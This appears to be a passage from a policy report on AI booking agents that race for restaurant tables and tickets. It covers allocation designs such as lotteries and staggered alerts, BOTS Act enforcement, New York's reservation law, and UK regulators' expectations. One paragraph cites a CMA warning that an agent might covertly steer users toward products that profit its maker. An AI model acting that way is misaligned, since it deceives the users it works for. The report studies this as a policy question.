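A lottery removes the reward for speed but rewards multiple entries. If one of the ten applicants in the earlier example can enter eleven times, there are twenty entries, and that applicant wins at least one of the two slots 81% of the time. Everyone else's chance falls from 20% to 10%. The others then have a reason to send more entries too, and applicants end up competing on the number of entries instead of the number of checks.

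Hagenbach and Kübler describe how scalpers flood ticket lotteries for events such as the Olympics and the football World Cup, because organisers can't always check identities at the gate. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that the batch system is unlikely to work for large concerts for the same reason. Randomised ticket queues can be flooded too. The seller gives everyone who arrives before the sale a random place in line, so arriving first brings no advantage, but a buyer with twenty accounts may get twenty places.

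Permits for public land are easier to protect, because a ranger can ask for identification. In 2012, the National Park Service introduced a lottery for the cable route up Yosemite's Half Dome, after permits sold out within minutes and some appeared for resale. Each permit names a leader who can't pass it on to a stranger. The lottery ended the rush to book, though most applicants still don't get a permit.

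A restaurant could check a name at the door in a few seconds, but it would then have to turn away a guest whose friend fell ill and gave them the booking. It could soften the rule by letting diners name a substitute when they enter the lottery.

Even honest entries can lead to duplicate holds. Suppose an agent enters lotteries at ten restaurants for the same Saturday, each with a 20% chance of winning. It wins two tables on average and has a 62% chance of winning at least two. Its user needs only one, so the rest go back on sale or stay empty. Batch allocation run separately by each restaurant could therefore make duplicate holds more common than they are now.

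The remedy is to run one lottery for many restaurants. Hagenbach and Kübler describe a method called random priority, in which applicants rank the slots they would accept. The computer draws one applicant at random, assigns that person their highest-ranked slot that is still free, and then draws the next. Each applicant gets at most one slot and can't gain by submitting a false ranking. The AI agents in the matching experiment described earlier mostly reported honestly under rules of this kind. But one platform can do this only for its own restaurants, so an agent can still enter another platform's lottery for the same evening.

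### Last-minute tables and favoured guests

If a table opens at five o'clock for dinner at eight, a daily batch would leave it empty. The platform could run a batch every fifteen minutes on the day of the dinner, or collect requests in advance and draw a name as soon as someone cancels. The Park Service does something similar at Half Dome, where it holds a second lottery two days before each hike for permits it expects to go unused.

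*No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024) describes a compromise called register-invite-book and notes that British Columbia and Singapore used closely related systems for Covid-19 vaccinations. People registered once, and the authorities later invited them to book as appointments became available. If people are invited in small groups, a fast responder can get ahead only of the others in the same group. According to one account, Singapore's system avoided surges of traffic on the booking site.

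The same idea would improve restaurant alerts. Suppose 200 people have asked for an alert about one table, and one of them has a sniping agent. If the platform alerts everyone at once, the agent's user always gets the table. If it alerts five people at random and gives them ten minutes, the agent's user has a 2.5% chance of being among them and getting the table. Each of the others has about a 0.5% chance, provided someone in the first group accepts. Speed still makes the agent's user five times as likely as anyone else to get the table, but no longer guarantees it. Inviting one person at a time would remove the advantage completely, though the table might stay empty if several people in turn didn't respond.

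An ordinary waiting list also removes the reward for speed, but it rewards joining early. Hakimov and colleagues mention Stockholm's list for rented flats, where the wait has reached 20 years and parents sign up newborn children. An agent could put its user on every list in town within minutes. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving lottery entrants an extra ticket for each period they have waited. This helps people who keep losing, but agents could enter every week just to build up tickets. A platform could discourage this by cancelling the tickets of anyone who wins and then declines.

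Money is the other way to choose among applicants. A small deposit does little to stop scalpers when slots are very scarce. In an example from the appendix to Hakimov and colleagues' paper, 20 people want 15 slots worth between 10 and 100 to them, and each booking requires a refundable deposit of 2. A scalper can still profit by charging 28. A person deciding whether to pay that price has about a 21% chance of getting a slot by applying directly and a 97% chance through the scalper. A much larger deposit might stop the scalper, but it would also exclude people who can't spare the cash for a few weeks. An auction removes most of the gain from speed because the winner pays close to what the slot is worth. It also favours richer customers more openly, which may be acceptable for a chef's table but is much harder to defend for a driving test.

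Restaurants may also dislike a lottery because it treats a guest of twenty years the same as a stranger. They could keep some tables for regulars and put the rest into a draw. If 12 of 20 tables went into the draw, newcomers would have fewer tables to compete for, but a fast agent would have no advantage in getting one.

The restaurants with the most intense races for tables have little financial reason to switch to a draw, because their tables fill either way. Platforms may lose from the change, since Resy's early alerts for certain cardholders would be worth nothing if everyone had the same chance in a draw. A draw would mainly benefit people who now lose the race and developers who restrain their agents, but neither group decides how a restaurant allocates its tables.

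## What bot and reservation laws have achieved

A legislature can make restaurants change their booking rules, which neither diners who lose tables to agents nor developers who restrain their agents can do. It could also hold every developer to the same limit on how often agents check for open tables. No developer would then lose tables by being the only one to hold back, and rivals would not have to agree among themselves to compete less.

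Existing laws do little to restrain personal booking agents, because legislators wrote most of them to stop scalpers. An agent that checks a restaurant's page all day and takes a cancelled table within a second isn't scalping if its user keeps the reservation.

### The BOTS Act

The main American law is the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. The official text, in govinfo's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices*, makes it unlawful for any person "to circumvent a security measure" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase. It also bans selling tickets obtained this way. Kelley Drye's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* explains that resellers are liable if they took part in the circumvention, or knew or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces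 the Act, and states can sue too.

The agent in the test case does not break this law, however often it checks. The Act applies only to tickets for concerts, plays, sports and similar public events at venues that seat more than 200, according to National Law Review's *The FTC BOTS Act*.

If the agent were seeking a returned concert ticket instead, liability would depend on how it got the ticket. Checking a page often and clicking quickly is not circumvention. But if the seller blocks an internet address after 20 checks in an hour and the agent continues from another address, that might be. Because the first clause does not mention resale, even a fan who keeps the ticket could be liable. The fan could argue that the block was meant to protect the seller's servers, not to enforce purchase limits or maintain a queue.

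The FTC hardly used the Act for years. Its first cases came in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers that had used automated software and hundreds of accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The settlements set penalties of over $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the full amount.

In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously. According to Pollstar (2025), the ticket broker Key Investment Group says the FTC sent it a draft complaint within minutes. The FTC sued the broker that August. *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (Moderelli, 2025) describes the suit as only the second enforcement of the law.

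The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and used 49 of them to buy 273 tickets for one Taylor Swift concert (complaint summarised in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC*, US District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026). That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, just under the concert's limit of six, so the per-account limit did little to restrain a buyer with many accounts.

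Key Investment Group argued that the Act covers only bots and that it used none. In April 2026 the judge rejected this argument because the Act applies to "any person" and never mentions bots. He added that the harm could come from bots, from the people who write their code, or from people who work together to achieve what bots do. His mention of people who write code is relevant to developers of booking agents, although no software developer was on trial. The judge also held that the Act applies regardless of how strictly the seller enforces its own limits, a reading that Key Investment Group (2025) had challenged in a separate suit against the FTC.

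The ruling only let the case continue, so the court has not yet decided whether the broker broke the law. The judge also let the broker's own suit continue, and in May the FTC asked the judge to reconsider that decision, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

Other cases have followed. In September 2025 the FTC sued Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, for allegedly enabling scalpers and profiting from their resales. A year later a judge ruled that Ticketmaster must face the suit (Houghton, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, 2026). In July 2026 a Georgia broker, Elite Events and Tickets, settled for $300,000. *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (Sicurella, 2026) reports that the case involved millions of dollars' worth of tickets, so the payment was at most about 15% of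 their value.

The largest case against a broker began in October. *FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics* (2026) describes the FTC's claim that the broker bypassed security measures to exceed purchase limits. WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) gives figures of more than 18 million tickets and $120 million from reselling them.

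The Act is now being enforced, but only against brokers and ticket sellers. No defendant has been a company whose software books tickets for people who plan to attend.

### New York's reservation law

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act is closer to the test case because it covers restaurants. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024, and it took effect in February 2025. 6sqft's *'Black market' NYC restaurant reservations banned by state law* (2024) describes the law's targets as services that use bots to get the best tables and then cause no-shows and late cancellations.

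The law, as published in FindLaw's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations*, bars a "third-party restaurant reservation service" from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with that restaurant. The term covers any website, app or other internet service that offers or arranges table bookings, unless the restaurant owns it or has authorised it by contract. Resy is exempt because it has such contracts. The law does not mention bots, speed or no-shows.

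The developer in the test case plausibly runs a service of this kind, since its agent arranges bookings over the internet. But the developer breaks the law only if it also lists, advertises, promotes or sells reservations. A general assistant with a monthly subscription that books one table for one user probably does none of these. An app that charges $30 for each table it gets at Carbone, one of the city's most sought-after restaurants, comes much closer to selling reservations. Whether either product is legal doesn't depend on whether it checks for tables once a day or once a second.

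The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, and each restaurant counts as a separate violation each day. A marketplace that lists 30 restaurants for 30 days therefore risks a penalty of up to $900,000. The law also covers anyone who causes another person to break it. In 2025 the New York State Legislature removed a sentence that would have let a state agency hold its own proceedings to recover penalties or restitution. Enforcement now seems to require a court case, and the statute provides no compensation for displaced diners.

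The threat of penalties was enough to make Appointment Trader, the most visible target, stop trading in New York City when the law took effect. By the end of 2024, the site had handled around $7 million in reservation sales, according to Columbia News Service. At its top commission of 30%, it would have earned $2.1 million from these sales across all its cities. Listing 30 New York restaurants for ten weeks could have cost it that much in penalties. Columbia News Service mentions no fine.

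Its founder, Frey, then planned a return with an AI chatbot. Users in most cities could still search for tables directly, but those in New York would describe what they wanted in a text box. The site would then connect them to other users, called concierges, who could supply it. Frey argued that the site itself would list and sell nothing. He also relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The site launched the new interface elsewhere in May 2025, and Frey was waiting to see how it performed before using it in New York.

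Lawyers and one of the law's sponsors doubted that this would work. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics said the case would depend on whether the state was regulating speech or conduct. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a similar defence from the rental sites HomeAway and Airbnb, because Santa Monica's rules concerned the bookings they processed and not the listings they displayed. That court's rulings do not bind courts in New York, but a commission on each sale looks more like conduct than speech. Appointment Trader's chatbot would also not slow the concierges' polling.

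In October 2026 Jackson asked whether the newer AI reservation apps were legal, given that New York was supposed to have regulated such services. Under the law's wording, that depends on what an app sells or advertises, not how it gets the table. About 18 months after the law took effect, an entrepreneur's agent was checking 4 Charles Prime Rib hundreds of times an hour, and it was Resy that acted.

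Columbia News Service reported in 2025 that lawmakers in California, Florida, Illinois, Louisiana and Nevada had introduced similar bills. Any law that copies New York's focus on unauthorised sales will not cover the test case either.

### Ticket rules in Britain and the EU

British regulations from 2018 make it a crime to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows, if the aim is financial gain. The offence covers sporting, cultural and recreational events, and in England and Wales the fine has no upper limit. The best-known prosecution of British touts who used bots relied on an older offence, fraudulent trading. A court jailed two of them in 2020, mostly over sales that predated the regulations.

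Since May 2022, EU law has barred traders from reselling event tickets to consumers if they bought them by using automated means to get around a purchase limit or other buying rules. The EU rule makes the reseller liable, whereas the British offence applies to the person who uses the software.

The table compares the four laws on the test case and two variations:

| | Agent takes a cancelled table for its user | Agent evades a block to buy its user one concert ticket | Broker uses software to exceed a ticket limit, then resells |
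|---|---|---|---|
| **US BOTS Act** | No | Possibly | Yes |
| **New York reservation law** | Probably not | No | No, it covers only restaurants |
| **UK regulations of 2018** | No | No | Yes |
| **EU resale rule** | No | No | Yes, if the buyers are consumers |

Britain's driving test rules do reach an agent that books for its own user, but they ban restrained and aggressive agents alike.

### What British regulators expect of personal agents

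Britain has no special law for personal agents, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, talked with Meta for several weeks before Muse launched there on 24 November. The CMA said that day that Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers and that discussions were continuing (CMA, 2026). Suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limitations, let users control how independently it acts, and avoid surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

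These duties protect the agent's user. Someone who loses a table to Muse is not Meta's customer in that transaction and does not benefit from clearer terms. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) has the same limit. It holds a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the consumers affected.

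Consumer law could still support restraint indirectly. A developer that advertises that its agents never hold two tables, then quietly lets subscribers do so, has probably misled them. The law would therefore discourage developers from quietly weakening their policies, which is one way restraint can fail. A developer whose agents poll booking sites aggressively may also have to warn users that this could get their accounts banned.

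Disclosure also has a drawback for the restrained developer, which may have to tell users that its agent will often lose contested tables. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, warns that an agent might not be a "faithful servant", for instance because it steers people towards products that earn its maker more. The regulator's concern is very different from that of displaced customers, who lose tables because a sniping agent serves its user faithfully. The interests of users and other diners can coexist if users know about the agent's limits when they choose it.

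The CMA gained the power to fine companies directly in 2025 and has since opened 20 investigations. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports more than £11.8 million in fines between April and October 2026. A large developer would therefore take a breach of these duties seriously, but it has little reason to fear a penalty for polling.

The CMA coordinates with the regulators for data protection, finance and communications through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In October the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In November it wrote to ministers about what the four regulators expect of firms (DRCF, 2026), and complained that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

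Loosemore also says that the regulators concentrate on consumers and that, to his knowledge, nobody senior in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. This gap affects displaced customers because someone who misses the only appointment at a public office may have no alternative, whereas a diner who misses a table can eat elsewhere.

### Resale can fall while polling does not

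The clearest change after New York's law is that Appointment Trader stopped selling reservations at the city's restaurants. Before that, users resold as many as 31 reservations a month for one restaurant, Bungalow, at prices of up to $291. Those sales may have ended, or they may have moved to private chats, where nobody counts them.

Even a complete end to resale would not show that polling had fallen. Suppose five of the ten agents in the earlier contest belong to scalpers, and for simplicity a table is worth $10 to each of them too. If a law removes the scalpers, the other five face less competition, and each does best by spending $1.60 instead of $0.90. Total spending falls from $9.00 to $8.00, a drop of only a ninth, even though half the agents are gone. A developer that alone limits its spending to $0.09 now wins 1.4% of the time instead of 1.1%, so the end of scalping hardly helps it.

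Data on no-shows could settle part of the question. Resy found that bookings made by bots and brokers ended in no-shows four times as often as other diners' bookings between October 2023 and April 2024, before the law. That could be compared with a matching figure from 2025 or 2026. The effect on the overall no-show rate might be small, though. If 5% of ordinary diners don't show up, and bots and brokers make 5% of bookings, the overall rate is 5.75%. Replacing all the bot and broker bookings with ordinary diners' bookings would lower it to 5%. Detecting that change reliably would take roughly 14,000 bookings before the law and as many after it, which is a lot for one restaurant but very few for Resy.

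A fair test would also compare New York with a city that has no such law, since agents became much more common everywhere over the same period. It would count automated checks per available table separately from resales. If resales fell in New York while checks rose equally in both cities, the law would have curbed scalping but had no effect on personal agents.

### Catching an agent that doesn't resell

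Brokers leave evidence that a personal agent may not. The complaint against Key Investment Group lists thousands of credit cards and invented names, along with hundreds of SIM cards. A personal agent may use one account, one card and its user's real name, and it never has to advertise a reservation to a buyer. If it checked for openings 5,000 times in a week, the only evidence would be in the platform's request logs.

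Cases are also slow. The Key Investment Group case concerns tickets from November 2022 onwards. The FTC began investigating in December 2023, and by April 2026 the court had decided only that the suit could proceed. A startup could launch an agent, attract users and be sold in less time.

The size of the penalties is a smaller problem. In the earlier contest, a developer with 20 contested attempts a month gained about $1,000 a year by breaking a truce. If one aggressive developer in a hundred were penalized each year, any penalty above $100,000 would make breaking the truce unprofitable, and Elite paid three times that. For a developer a hundred times as large, the penalty would have to exceed $10 million. Consumer law has penalties on this scale, but they can't deter legal conduct.

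The CMA's rules apply to any company that offers an agent to British consumers, but they can also be harder to enforce against foreign developers. Fines work best against companies with money or business in Britain, such as Meta, and a two-person company abroad may have neither.

Self-hosted agents are even harder to regulate. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes how British regulators divide responsibility among the company that provides the model, the one that builds the system and the one that uses it. The regulators will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence from any organisation. But consumer law imposes duties on businesses, not on someone who runs an agent at home to book their own dinner. A state could make such people liable under a separate law, but it would then have to pursue thousands of them over a single booking each.

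### Banning a tactic, or giving someone a duty

A law could ban the tactic itself by limiting automated checks to four per restaurant per hour and live bookings to one per person for each meal. It would apply to both companies and hobbyists and leave restrained agents legal. Most large developers would probably comply, which in the earlier contest is enough to make restraint worthwhile if no more than one agent in ten ignores the limits. The main drawback is that fixed limits may soon seem too strict or too loose, so a regulator should be able to change them.

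A cap on automated booking is much better than a ban because it limits only excessive use and lets everyone keep their agent. *Agentic AI and consumers* notes that the effort of dealing with companies weighs most on households with less time, confidence or capacity. A person who can't type quickly, or a carer who can't watch a screen at nine in the morning, may depend on an agent to book anything popular. Exempting disabled people from a ban would help some of them, but they would have to prove a disability to book a table, and busy people would still lose out.

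Another approach is to make developers responsible for what their agents do. They would have to build in the limits, keep records and answer for breaches, much as a business already answers for its agent under consumer law. A regulator could then inspect a few dozen companies instead of millions of users. The duty would not cover self-hosted agents unless it also applied to the people who distribute booking tools.

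The House version of the US Congress' *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) would have banned the sale of software designed mainly to get around ticket purchase limits, or with little other commercial use. The final law dropped this ban. The proposal would have covered a scalper's bot but probably not a general assistant, since booking is only one of an assistant's many uses. Because it applied only to sales, it also would not have covered a "snipe" command that a hobbyist gives away for free.

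The remaining option is to place a duty on platforms, which receive every online request and can slow down an agent without knowing who made it or where its owner lives. A law could require them to enforce their posted limits equally, publish how many contested tables go to agents, or allocate those tables in batches. Batch allocation would most help developers that restrain their agents.

The Ticketmaster case is an early test of how much responsibility a platform has for buyers who break its limits. Live Nation told the court that the FTC was distorting the BOTS Act and punishing Ticketmaster for scalpers' abuse, according to Houghton's *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (2026). The objection is somewhat persuasive when a platform tries to stop bots and fails, but much less so when it knowingly profits from them.

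Platform liability could also lead to too much blocking. If a platform is liable for every bot it lets in but not for the customers it wrongly shuts out, it will refuse many harmless agents, including those that disabled people use. The law should therefore let declared agents in as long as they keep to the limits, and give blocked users a quick way to appeal.

Preventing duplicate holds still requires a duty on developers, because a platform can't see what an agent has booked elsewhere. Apart from the user, only the developer can know about all the bookings.
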